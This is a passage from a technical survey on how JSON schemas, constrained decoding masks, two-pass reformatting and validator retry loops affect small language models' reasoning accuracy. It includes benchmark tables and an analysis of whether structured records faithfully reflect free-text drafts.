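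Asking for JSON can make a model worse at mathematics, possibly because it changes how much working the model writes. In about 110,000 paired responses, 71% of the structured ones were shorter than the prose version, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Answers that had been right in prose were most likely to turn wrong where the format changed the length most, in either direction. More than 40% turned wrong at those extremes, and the pattern was nearly the same with and without a mask. This evidence is only a correlation, though, and Lee and colleagues drew a single random response per question, so some answers would have flipped on a rerun anyway.

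Format instructions also tend to be longer and more demanding than "think step by step". Fan controlled for this with a third prompt that asked for the same content as the JSON schema (known values, approach, checked steps) but let the model write it in prose. On 100 hard competition problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 62% with a short prompt, 54% with the detailed prose prompt and 34% with JSON. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89%, 81% and 53%. For these two models, the extra instructions accounted for between a fifth and a third of the drop from the short prompt to JSON. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with all three prompts.

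Fan concludes that a required format harms accuracy when a model has no spare capacity, but not otherwise. On easy word problems, JSON moved all four models' scores by 4 points or less. However, a model's accuracy score doesn't show how much spare capacity it has. Haiku and Sonnet did equally well on the hard problems in prose, but only Haiku's score dropped sharply in JSON. GPT-4o-mini normally scored about 90% on an object-tracking task, yet it lost 24 points in JSON.

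The evidence that the required format doesn't affect Sonnet is also weaker than it looks. When Fan later reran its longest schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93%. Fan attributes the drop to changes on the provider's servers. That may be right, but Sonnet's scores under the other conditions held steady.

The results from Lee and colleagues partly support applying Fan's idea to small models, which are near their limits on more tasks. Without a mask, Qwen3-8B lost slightly more than Qwen3-32B (6.6 points against 5.8), and OLMo 3 7B lost more than its 32-billion-parameter relative (3.5 against 0.9). But SmolLM3-3B lost less than Qwen3-32B did, so size is a poor guide to the loss across model families.

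Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, make the strongest case that format often doesn't matter. Simple accuracy comparisons on GPT-4o showed both gains and losses across eight reasoning tasks. They used causal inference to separate the effect of the format from that of the instructions, and found that format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. In three of the other five, the wording of the instructions was part of the cause.

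This conflicts less with Fan's results than it first appears to. GPT-4o gained 2 points from JSON on the easy word problems and lost 12 on the hard ones, so whether a study finds an effect depends heavily on its tasks. Neither result is much evidence about a model with 3 billion parameters.

### Running out of tokens

Haiku's collapse turned out to have a mundane explanation. Fan had capped responses at 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON responses hit the cap, nearly all of them with wrong answers. Fan then raised the cap and left the prompt alone:

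| Haiku 4.5 on hard problems | Accuracy | Responses cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, 2,048 tokens | 88.7% | 0% |
| JSON, 2,048 tokens | 52.5% | 49% |
| JSON, 4,096 tokens | 81.7% | 9% |
| JSON, 8,192 tokens | 84.0% | 2% |

With enough tokens, Haiku did slightly better in JSON than it had with the detailed prose prompt under the original cap. Most of the loss of accuracy that had seemed to come from JSON was therefore due to length, and a developer can avoid it by raising the cap and accepting slower answers.

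GPT-4o-mini never hit the cap, and quadrupling its budget raised its score only from 34% to 36%. Fan infers that formatting and reasoning compete for capacity, because the same network has to keep track of brackets, field order and the mathematics at once. Fan reached this conclusion by elimination, and nobody has observed the competition directly. Fan also sorted the 25 problems that GPT-4o-mini solved in prose but failed in JSON. The model skipped reasoning in 8, took a wrong approach in 8 and made arithmetic errors in 7. This pattern does not point to a particular mechanism.

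Accuracy fell as the schema grew. With a 117-character schema containing a single reasoning field and an answer, GPT-4o-mini scored 58%, about the same as in prose. Its score dropped to 47% with a 177-character schema that required structured steps, and to 36% with the full 1,774-character schema. Fan acknowledges that the schemas differ in prompt length, number of fields and depth of nesting, so it isn't clear which of the three lowers accuracy. Still, the results suggest to developers that JSON with one free-text reasoning field has little effect on accuracy, and that each further requirement risks reducing it.

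### Losing the room to reason

Fan's smallest schema had a field for the answer but none for reasoning. With that schema, GPT-4o scored 17% on the hard problems, compared with 59% when the schema had one reasoning field. When the interface forced GPT-4o-mini to reply with a function call (a set of named arguments for a program, with no surrounding text), it scored 10%, compared with 60% in prose. Its typical response was also less than half as long.

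In the answer-only test, however, Haiku stayed at 90% and GPT-4o-mini dropped only to 54%. Fan requested the schemas but did not enforce them with a mask, so these models may have written their working outside the JSON, which a mask would have prevented.

In a side study, Ray tested four models that are small by any definition on 20 problems from each of five task families. Accuracy was 26.8% with a masked schema that had only an answer field, and rose to 36.5% when a field for a short rationale was added. Ray also ran a mode in which the models had to write a typed trace, with each step as a structured record, but reports no accuracy for it, so developers who want readable steps can't tell from this study how that format affects accuracy.

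A reasoning field doesn't always restore what the schema took away. On last-letter puzzles with four names, Nguyen and colleagues compared reasoning inside a JSON field with reasoning in prose followed by a short JSON answer, and masked the JSON in both cases. The weaker models could hardly do the task inside JSON:

| Model | Reasoning inside JSON | Reasoning in prose, answer in JSON |
|---|---|---|
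| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.8% | 65.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.2% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.6% | 76.4% |

One sample output from Nguyen and colleagues suggests a possible reason for the gap. Without a mask, a model worked through the names in prose before writing the JSON, whose "reason" field said only that it had taken the last letter of each word. If the weaker models use that field for a summary, a mask that starts at the first bracket would leave only the summary, without the working. Nguyen and colleagues don't test this. On GSM8K the gap was much smaller, at 63% against 76% for Qwen3-1.7B and 72% against 78% for Llama 3 8B.

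### The cost of the mask itself

With the prompt fixed, Nguyen and colleagues found that masking never lowered average accuracy on GSM8K or on the last-letter tasks, as their theorem predicts. A mask that enforced only the layout often changed little. Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% on last letters with or without this mask when it reasoned in prose first. When the mask also required exactly four letters, the score rose to 71.0%. This 17.4-point gain is the largest they report for this kind of constraint, and it depends on knowing the answer's length in advance.

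Other gains in their results are even larger but less meaningful. Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 87% on GSM8K in JSON, but only 0.2% of its unmasked outputs had parsed under the strict rules. Those rules reject JSON wrapped in code fences, which most software could strip with one line of code.

Strict scoring explains most of the apparent disagreement with Lee and colleagues, who give credit for a right answer in any form. Their results for OLMo 3 7B can support either conclusion, depending on the scoring. Averaged over the three benchmarks, masking lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 61.0% under their scoring. But only 39.3% of the unmasked outputs were valid, so no more than that could have been both valid and correct. With the mask, 91.2% were valid. Even if all the invalid 8.8% contained right answers, subtracting them from the 61.0% leaves at least 52.2% both valid and correct. Masking therefore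 lowered accuracy by 3.2 points when a right answer counts in any form, but raised it by at least 12.9 points when the output must also be valid.

The 3-point loss is still real, and in some settings the mask lowered accuracy by far more than that average. On competition mathematics in JSON, SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 points when the prompt only asked for the format and 22.8 when the mask was added. For Qwen3-8B, the loss rose from 9.1 to 15.6 points. For small models on this kind of task, it is only roughly true that most of the loss comes from the prompt.

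The grammars may be partly responsible. The XML grammar in this study didn't allow the characters < and > inside the reasoning, so a model couldn't write an inequality in the usual way. JSON restricts the backslash, which is common in mathematical notation. In both cases the mask rules out text that a model would naturally write while solving a problem, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't hold once the mask covers the reasoning.

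A mask that contradicts the prompt can lower accuracy. In a small experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked four Qwen models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then masked both words and allowed only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by between 5.6 and 9.2 points, even though the models could still express either judgement. A schema whose category names differ from those in the prompt could accidentally have the same effect.

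The effect of a required format may also depend on how a model was trained. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo tested 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have learned only to continue text, but often made models that had also been trained to follow instructions worse at generation tasks. Most small models that people deploy have had this instruction training.

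### Wrong but valid

Ray's main experiment covers the smallest models. Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B each attempted 1,000 simple synthetic problems in five modes, for 15,000 generations in all. The comparison of interest is between a prompt that asks for JSON and a mask that enforces a schema with only an answer field:

| Outcome | JSON requested | JSON enforced by a mask |
|---|---|---|
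| Valid output | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, in valid output or not | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in valid output | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answer in valid output | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The headline loss in accuracy is 8.7 points, but for a program that can use only valid output, the loss is 1 point, which is within the margin of error. The mask changed the kind of failure. More than a third of the outputs were malformed without it, and the program could reject those and try again. With the mask, the program accepted every output, and the share of accepted answers that were right fell from about one in five to one in nine. A team that tracks only how many outputs parse would see this as a big improvement. Ray recommends tracking the rate of valid but wrong outputs separately, which seems sensible for any system that acts on what a small model writes.

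The results varied widely across the five task families. Two provide almost no information about the mask's effect, because the models got at most 0.5% right in either mode. On true-or-false logic questions, the models scored 37% without the mask and 33% with it, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Nearly all of the loss came from the remaining two families.

On two-step arithmetic, accuracy fell from 32.2% without masking to 5.3% with it. Only 33% of the unmasked outputs were valid, and 3.3% were both valid and right, so about 43% of the malformed outputs had the right answer, compared with 10% of the valid ones. This is likely because the malformed outputs included some working, which the answer-only schema forbids, but Ray doesn't report what they contained.

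SmolLM2 is the exception. Ray's averages imply that its accuracy rose from about 13% to 19% under the mask, because it was bad at producing JSON by itself. Ray's main measure, the "constraint tax", counts any gain as zero, so this improvement appears in the results as no tax. Valid but wrong outputs still rose by 37 points. SmolLM2's accuracy also varied between vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running models, while the Qwen results were similar on both.

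A slightly larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, also lost accuracy with the mask, falling from 39.0% to 23.7% on the same kinds of problem. All of its right answers without the mask were in valid output, so counting right answers in malformed output can't explain the drop.

### The calendar experiment

Ray found a large drop in accuracy on a task that needs hardly any reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B read a meeting request and had to copy the date, start time, duration, attendee and topic into a JSON object. Ray ran 200 requests in each mode. All of the outputs were valid in both modes, but the number of correct ones fell from 183 (91.5%) without the mask to 96 (48.0%) with it.

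All 104 failures under the mask had the wrong duration, and 102 had no other error. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo became a valid 180-minute entry that a calendar program would have accepted.

None of the drawbacks described so far explains this result. The model had no calculation to do, so it didn't need room to reason. Nothing suggests that it ran out of tokens, since every object was complete and the two modes took almost the same time (1.63 and 1.69 seconds). The mask is the remaining explanation, but the result conflicts with the no-harm theorem. The mask should have had almost nothing to remove, because all 200 unmasked outputs were valid. With the same prompt and greedy decoding, a mask that allows every valid output would have reproduced those 200 word for word.

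So at least one assumption must have failed, and the paper doesn't settle which. There are several candidates:

- **The prompts may have differed.** Ray doesn't state that both modes used the same prompt. The printed template says "Return only JSON" and gives the name of the tool, but it doesn't list the field names. Yet every unmasked output had exactly the six required argument fields, including "start_time" and "duration_minutes", and no others. A model this small would be very unlikely to guess those names 200 times in a row. Either the printed template is incomplete or the unmasked mode got more information.
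- **The mask may have been narrower than the schema.** A validator accepts JSON fields in any order and with any spacing, while some engines force a fixed order. The model may have preferred to write the duration first, as the request does, and the engine may have made it write the title, date and time before that. The correct answer would then still be possible, but not in the form the model was likely to give.
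- **The sampling settings may have differed.** Ray doesn't report them. A higher temperature, which makes the random draw less predictable, could produce more errors in one mode.
- **The engine may have had a bug.** Duration is the only number in the schema, so a fault in how the software handles numbers would fit the pattern of errors. Engines do disagree about what a schema allows. .txt gives the example of two engines that have both read "2026" in a date field and differ on whether a slash may come next.

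The prompt seems the most likely cause, given the missing field names, but it doesn't obviously explain why only the duration went wrong. The fall in Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy is similarly puzzling, as is the drop from 29.0% to 16.5% on the main experiment's object-tracking task, where 98.7% of outputs were valid even without the mask. A bug in a single program is less plausible there, because Ray got similar Qwen results from vLLM and SGLang, but Ray didn't repeat the calendar task on a second program.

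The experiment is therefore good evidence that turning on a schema in a real system can make a small model less accurate, but poor evidence that masking alone does so. Turning on the schema changes the prompt handling, the engine and the mask together, and the parser will not detect a problem. Finding the cause would require running both modes with an identical prompt and recording how much probability the mask removes at each token, especially just before the duration.

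## Reasoning freely first and applying the format afterwards

Small models often lose accuracy when they have to work out an answer and fill in a schema at the same time. Several methods recover much of that accuracy by letting the model reason in ordinary prose first and applying the format afterwards. However, these methods don't ensure that the structured output matches the reasoning that came before it.

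### Two-pass reformatting

The simplest method calls a model twice. The first prompt contains only the question, and the model answers in prose. The second contains the prose answer and the format instructions, and the model writes the structured version, with or without a mask.

Lee and colleagues tested this on their 72 combinations of model, task and format, using the same model for both calls. Compared with writing the structured answer directly, two passes significantly raised accuracy in 42 combinations and lowered it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. The three small models ended up close to their accuracy in prose, or above it:

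| Change from prose accuracy, in points | Science questions, one pass / two | Mathematics, one pass / two | Logic puzzles, one pass / two |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | +3 / +4 | −10 / 0 | −6 / +1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −5 / +4 | −7 / +1 | −4 / +2 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5 / +7 | −8 / −1 | −11 / +1 |

Oddly, the reformatted answers were more accurate than the originals. Perhaps the scoring software missed some correct answers in the prose and found them in the structured version. But the second prompt also repeated the question, so the model could have solved it again and changed its answer. Lee and colleagues don't separate these explanations. The difference may not matter to a developer who only wants accuracy, but it should matter to anyone who reads the structured version as an account of the first answer.

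The second call, which applies the format, can also lower scores. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to put its logic-puzzle answers into LaTeX. When the prompt gave the grammar without worked examples, two passes scored 36 points below answering in prose, and one pass scored 31 points below. With examples, two passes scored 3 points above prose.

Some models have a thinking mode, in which they write a scratchpad before the visible answer, separating reasoning from formatting in a single call. Thinking mode raised accuracy in 43 of the 72 combinations but lowered it in 11, mostly on logic puzzles. At most 3% of the sentences in any model's scratchpad mentioned the format, so the models seem to have reasoned much as they would have without it.

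Fan used one prompt that told the model to think first and format second, then calculated how much of the lost accuracy this recovered:

recovery = (delayed − simultaneous) / (prose − simultaneous).

On hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 59.6% in prose, 37.4% when it reasoned in JSON and 56.7% when it applied the format after reasoning, which recovered 87% of the lost accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 80%, but this is weak evidence for separating reasoning from formatting, because raising the token limit alone had recovered about as much. Neither model's size is public, so the results from Lee and colleagues are a better guide to small models.

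### Switching to the format in a single pass

Two-pass reformatting roughly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, describe a cheaper method called In-Writing, which needs one call:

1. The model writes freely, without a mask.
2. The software checks each new token against a short list of triggers.
3. When the model produces a trigger, the software discards it and turns on the mask.
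4. The model writes the structured output with its reasoning still in context, and generation stops when the output is complete.

A mask triggered by an opening brace can cut the reasoning short, because a model may write a brace in the middle of its reasoning as well as at the start of a JSON object. Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.9% on the GSM8K word problems with both the brace and the end token as triggers. It scored 93.4% with only the end token, which a model produces when it has finished.

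The end-token version adds only 5 to 20 tokens to a free answer. On GSM8K without worked examples, SmolLM3-3B scored 46.7% when it reasoned inside JSON, 81.8% when the much larger Qwen3-32B extracted the answer from its prose, and 83.0% with In-Writing. Qwen3-8B was an exception, as in the earlier last-letter tests, and scored 78.4% inside JSON and 74.0% with In-Writing. The published algorithm writes no JSON if the model reaches its token limit while still reasoning, so a developer should force the switch to JSON before that limit.

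In these comparisons, In-Writing and extraction by Qwen3-32B used identical reasoning, so any difference between them arose in the last step. On the last-letter puzzles, In-Writing was right and Qwen3-32B was wrong for 11.8% of SmolLM3's answers, while the reverse was true for only 0.7%. Nguyen and colleagues credit part of this difference to the mask, which forbids the spaces that models often put between the letters. The mask is useful here, but it also means that the record can contain a different answer from the reasoning.

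### CRANE and the limits of answer-only grammars

CRANE alternates between free and constrained writing. Instructions and worked examples in the prompt teach the model to put formulas between double angle brackets. The mask turns on when the model opens these brackets and off when it closes them. Models write these formulas during their reasoning as well as at the end, so the free prose contains formulas that a program can read.

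Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) also prove in *CRANE* that a grammar permitting only a finite set of final answers can make some problems impossible for a model to solve. Suppose a model must say whether a map of one-way streets contains a route from one place to another. If the grammar allows only "0" or "1", the model must decide in a single pass through the network. These models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers, so each pass can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps, however large the map. Any finite list of answers creates the same problem, because the longest answer limits the number of passes.

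The masked model can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by fixed-depth circuits whose gates can count their inputs. The street problem is among the hardest in another class, NL, so the masked model could solve it only if TC⁰ and NL were equal. This limit disappears if the model can write intermediate steps. Banerjee and colleagues show that putting a reasoning part R before the answer grammar G lets a suitable transformer carry out any computation of t(n) steps, where t(n) is a polynomial in the input length n. The transformer writes about one token per step, and its final answer still obeys G.

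The proof relies on several assumptions:

- **The set of permitted outputs is finite.** A JSON schema with an unlimited text field allows infinitely many outputs, so the result doesn't cover it.
- **The number of layers is fixed, and numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length.** The analysis also treats decoding as deterministic.
- **TC⁰ and NL are different classes.** Theorists widely believe this.
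- **The transformer suits the computation.** The positive half of the result shows that such a transformer exists. It doesn't show that a trained model with 3 billion parameters will find the right steps.

The theorem is about inputs of growing length, so it doesn't rule out solving any particular small puzzle. It is a good reason to distrust answer-only schemas on hard problems, but it can't explain why accuracy also falls with schemas that have a reasoning field.

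Banerjee and colleagues tested CRANE on GSM-Symbolic, which replaces the numbers in word problems with variables and asks for a formula, and on FOLIO, where the model translates statements into formal logic for a theorem prover:

| Task and model | Mask from the start | Free reasoning | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22% | 26% | 31% |
| GSM-Symbolic, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29% | 29% | 38% |
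| GSM-Symbolic, Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 30% | 33% |
| FOLIO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28.1% | 18.7% | 31.0% |
| FOLIO, Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 37.0% | 42.4% |
| FOLIO, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 32.0% | 46.3% |

On FOLIO, masking from the start did at least as well as free reasoning. The FOLIO grammar lets the model reason in comments, and many of the unmasked outputs failed to compile. CRANE's lead over plain masking with Qwen2.5-Math-7B is six of the 203 test problems.

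Nguyen and colleagues report much higher scores for In-Writing than for CRANE on GSM-Symbolic, such as 59% against 33% with Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison isn't fair, because they marked In-Writing's formulas by hand and accepted different division and rounding operators as equivalent, but took CRANE's scores from its original paper, which used a solver to check the formulas. Some of the gap may still be real, because CRANE's grammar didn't allow the function for rounding to the nearest whole number.

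### Writing a draft before constrained decoding

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Structured Generation in LLMs*, propose a form of two-pass generation and explain why it should work. The model first writes a free draft, then writes the structured output under a mask, with the draft in context. The conference version is titled *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*.

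Their argument concerns Z, the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at each step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is log(1/Z) between the masked and unmasked probabilities. Over a whole output these costs add up to what Reddy and colleagues call the projection tax:

tax = E[ log(1/Z₁) + log(1/Z₂) + … + log(1/Z_T) ],

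where E is the average over masked outputs. A step with Z = 0.9 costs about 0.1, while one with Z = 0.01 costs 4.6. A model that is about to write "The answer is 14" gives very little probability to an opening brace, so the first token alone can be expensive. With a finished draft in context, the JSON version is a much more natural continuation, and Z rises. In one of their examples, the masked model gave a probability of 0.46 to the wrong answer, 27. After a draft it gave almost all the probability to the right one, 14.

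A high tax does not necessarily cause errors, though. If the schema allows only one token at some point, forcing that token doesn't rule out any answer. Any harm has to come later, when the model continues from a beginning it would rarely have written. Reddy and colleagues prove that masking can't change expected accuracy (counting only valid outputs) by more than √(tax/2). But accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so this bound is useless once the tax reaches 2, and forcing an opening brace with a probability below about 0.14 is enough to reach it. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments support the method better than the mathematics does.

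The scores below count an answer only if it is both right and valid:

| Model | GSM8K, mask only | GSM8K, draft first | MATH500, mask only | MATH500, draft first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.2% | 39.0% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.4% | 73.9% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 73.2% | 84.5% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.6% | 91.3% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9% | 83.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |

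The smallest models improved greatly, although the 1-billion-parameter model still got 61% of the easier problems wrong. The schema for both tests had a "steps" field, so the mask-only models could write out their reasoning too. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain either. Averaged across models, one draft followed by one masked output scored 78% on GSM8K, whereas a majority vote over 13 masked outputs scored 73%. The main results don't include the accuracy of the drafts alone, so they don't show how often the second step changed a right answer to a wrong one or corrected a wrong one.

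The model that formats the drafts can be smaller than the one that writes them. A 7-billion-parameter model writing drafts and a 1.5-billion-parameter model formatting them scored about 91% on GSM8K, compared with 86% for a masked 14-billion-parameter model. The system can also write several drafts and keep the one with the lowest tax, which favors drafts that are easy to format, whether or not they are right.

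### The record written afterwards

In the schema that Reddy and colleagues use for GSM8K, "steps" comes before "answer". This is normally a sensible precaution. But if the model has already reached an answer in its draft, the order of the fields says little about how it got there. The steps could be:

- a summary that condenses the whole draft;
- a selection that leaves things out, such as an abandoned attempt or a remark that influenced the answer;
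- a fresh justification, written to fit an answer the model already had.

The grading rubric from the first section shows why these are hard to tell apart from the record alone. Its four criteria have weights 2, 3, 1 and 4. Suppose the model's draft says only that the student's answer is fairly good and deserves about 7. The model then has to fill in marks that add up to 7. It can mark the first, third and fourth criteria as met (2 + 1 + 4), or the second and fourth (3 + 4). Either record is well-formed and self-consistent, even though the draft never considered the criteria.

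A short record can also hide bad reasoning behind a right answer. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate In-Writing with a puzzle in which five dancers swap partners five times, and Llama 3 8B correctly concludes that Bob ends up with Helga. The JSON contains only the letter of that option, but the prose above it names the wrong partner four times. After the second swap, for example, it pairs Bob with Lola when he should be with Sam. These mistakes happen not to affect Bob's final partner, so they can't be detected if only the JSON is kept.

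The JSON record sometimes contradicts the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues give two examples from GSM8K but don't estimate how common such contradictions are. In one, the reasoning ends with $52,500 and the JSON contains 52. It looks as if the schema didn't allow the comma and the model closed the field there, though the paper doesn't confirm this. In the other, the reasoning ends with 0 and the JSON contains 30, a number from earlier in the reasoning. Neither answer is correct in either case.

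### What to keep so that the record can be checked

Checking a record against the reasoning requires material that software often throws away:

- **The complete, unedited draft.** If the system wrote several drafts, it should keep the rejected ones and the scores it used to choose between them.
- **The prompts, models and settings for each step.** These show, for example, whether the second model saw the question again and could have solved it afresh.
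- **The source of each field.** The simplest form is the position of the passage in the draft that supports the field. A field without a source should carry a label saying that it is new.
- **The probability that the mask removed at each token.** A large value inside an answer field suggests that the mask may have changed the answer.

A program can then confirm that each passage exists and contains the value in the field. This would catch the "52", because 52 never appears as a separate number in the reasoning. It might miss the "30", because a model that chose its own sources could cite the sentence where 30 is the number of letters someone has already stamped. A person or another model still has to judge whether the passage supports the field.

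To find what the record omits, a reviewer has to start from the draft and look at the passages that no field cites. Following links from the record to the draft doesn't reveal these omissions. For example, if the draft mentions that this student usually scores about 7 and the record doesn't, the remark would be among the uncited passages.

Even a perfect match between the record and the draft would show only that the record is accurate, not that the answer depended on the draft. Nwadike and colleagues argue that researchers who use traces as evidence of reasoning should test whether the traces represent the model's decision process, and report the result.

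### Evidence on agreement

No published study appears to measure how often a structured record agrees with the free draft it was based on. Reddy and colleagues report a "faithfulness" comparison in which a judge model preferred summaries written from a draft about 80% of the time, but the judge compared the summaries with the prompt, not with the drafts.

The closest evidence comes from further tests by Xiong and colleagues on models that write a long draft and then a final answer in prose. They changed the conclusion of a draft and checked whether the final answer matched the new conclusion. They also compared the answer a model gave immediately after the draft with the one it gave after a further explanation. The models often added new reasoning after the draft and frequently departed from its conclusion. A "steps" field also gives a model room to do this. Xiong and colleagues point out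 that departing from the draft can make the answer more accurate if the draft's conclusion was wrong.

*ReFIne* (2025) reverses the order. The model writes its understanding of the problem, the relevant facts and a plan in labelled sections, then reasons freely. A 32-billion-parameter judge model gives each section a 1 if the reasoning matches it and a 0 if not. The plan fails if the reasoning skips, adds or reorders a single step. A similar judge could compare a draft with a later record, but it would need a looser standard, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. Someone would also have to check the judge's accuracy.

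Until such measurements exist, storing the full draft with a short record of only the answer seems safer than writing a "steps" field afterwards, which readers could easily mistake for the original reasoning. Where a program needs to read the steps, CRANE's bracketed formulas have an advantage because the model writes them while it reasons.

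## Validating steps and retrying

A program that can read a model's steps can also reject them and prompt the model to try again. Because this validator runs on a finished step or trace, it can check things that an ordinary schema doesn't express, such as whether a sum is right. The benefit of retrying depends mainly on how well the validator separates correct traces from wrong ones, and extra attempts can't make up for an inaccurate validator.

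### The retry loop

Most systems of this kind follow the same steps:

1. The model writes a trace and an answer.
2. The validator checks them. If it accepts them, the system returns the answer and stops.
3. If the validator rejects them, the system may add the error to the prompt, for example "step 4 gives 12 × 3 as 38".
4. The model rewrites the faulty step or the whole trace, and the validator checks again.
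5. The system stops after a fixed number of attempts, whether or not one has passed.

Systems differ in what they do when every attempt fails validation. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) allows up to five rounds of repair and then returns the last answer anyway. *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) describes a system that gives no answer. Returning the last answer is risky unless the output includes a flag showing whether it passed, because the next program can't otherwise distinguish a validated answer from one that failed every check.

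Developers also choose whether to send the error back to the model. If they don't, each retry is just a new sample. Including the error can help the model correct its output, but it may change the wrong part. Suppose the marks in the grading rubric from the first section add up to 7, the model has written a grade of 8, and the validator reports the mismatch. The model could change the grade to 7, or it could keep the 8 and change the marks to false, true, true and true, since 3 + 1 + 4 = 8. Both versions pass the check, but in the second the model chose the marks to fit the grade.

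### What each validator can see

The same rubric shows how validators differ in reach:

| Validator | An error it can catch | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Schema check | "partly" in a true-or-false field | A grade of 8 when the marks add up to 7 |
| Arithmetic check | A grade of 8 when the marks add up to 7 | A mark that breaks a rule such as "criterion 4 requires criterion 2" |
| Logic solver | A mark that breaks such a rule | A mark that misreports what the student wrote |
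| Judging model | A mark that misreports what the student wrote | Any mistake that the judge also finds plausible |

Validators lower in the table can check more, but they also make more mistakes. A schema check is almost never wrong about whether an output fits the schema. A judging model can read the student's answer, but it may misread it in the same way as the model it is judging.

Narrow checks can also reject correct work. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of a rule that treats "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers. This is one reason researchers train models as validators. Some score only the final answer, while others score every step. Step labels are expensive to write by hand, so many projects produce them automatically, counting a step as correct if a model can reach the right final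 answer from it within a few attempts. A validator trained on such labels learns which steps tend to lead to right answers, and a false step can count as correct if the model usually recovers from it.

### What retrying buys

Suppose a trace is correct with probability p, and the validator accepts correct traces at rate s and wrong ones at rate f. Each attempt then ends in one of three ways:

- correct and accepted, with probability ps;
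- wrong and accepted, with probability (1 − p)f;
- rejected, with the remaining probability.

If attempts are independent, a rejection just leads to another draw with the same three probabilities. Retrying therefore affects how soon the loop ends but not the mix of answers it ends on. Among accepted traces, the share that are correct is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f),

however many retries the system allows.

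Take a small model with p = 0.4 and a fairly good validator with s = 0.95 and f = 0.3. An attempt is correct and accepted with probability 0.38, and wrong and accepted with probability 0.18. So 0.38/0.56, or about 68%, of accepted traces are correct:

| Attempts allowed | Questions with an accepted answer | Accepted and correct | Accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 38% | 18% |
| 2 | 81% | 55% | 26% |
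| 3 | 91% | 62% | 29% |
| No limit | 100% | 68% | 32% |

Allowing three attempts instead of one produces far more right answers, but it also raises the share of questions that end with an approved wrong answer from 18% to 29%. To raise the share of approved answers that are correct above 68%, a developer needs a better model or a better validator. Lowering f, the rate at which the validator approves wrong answers, from 0.3 to 0.1 would raise that share to 86%.

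*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a more general version, in which a system draws several attempts, possibly from different models, and picks at random among those that pass. For a single model the limit is the same, and Iyengar calls it the precision ceiling.

A validator with s = f has no effect on accuracy. A schema check on output that is already well-formed accepts everything, so s = f = 1 and correctness stays at 40%. In Ray's unmasked JSON outputs, about 61% of the right answers and 62% of the wrong ones were in valid output, so retrying until the output parsed would not have raised accuracy. On the two-step arithmetic problems, retrying would have lowered accuracy, because only 10% of right answers were in valid output, compared with 44% of wrong ones. Both conclusions assume that every question is equally hard, which isn't true in practice.

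### Hard questions and repeated attempts

The formula holds for one question with a fixed p. Across a set of questions, retrying can make accepted answers less reliable. Suppose the model solves half of the questions 80% of the time and never solves the other half. The average is still 0.4, and the validator is the same as before:

| Attempts allowed | Questions with an accepted answer | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
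|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 68% |
| 2 | 74% | 61% |
| 3 | 83% | 56% |
| No limit | 100% | 46% |

The easy questions mostly pass on the first attempt, so most retries are on hard ones. The model can't solve the hard questions, so any answer to them that passes is a validator error. In this example, an answer that first passes on the third attempt is correct only 14% of the time.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found evidence of this in practice when human experts rechecked mathematical solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. The share of false acceptances rose with the number of attempts a problem had needed, and judging models underestimated the issue. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) analyzes a similar mixture of easy and hard tasks, and Iyengar cites this line of work for the finding that the best number of attempts is often small. A system should therefore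 record how many attempts each answer took, because an answer accepted after many attempts deserves less trust.

The mixture is also realistic for a small model. Iyengar reports that Llama 3 8B solves 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would be correct 96% of the time. Calculated from the problems' actual solve rates, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

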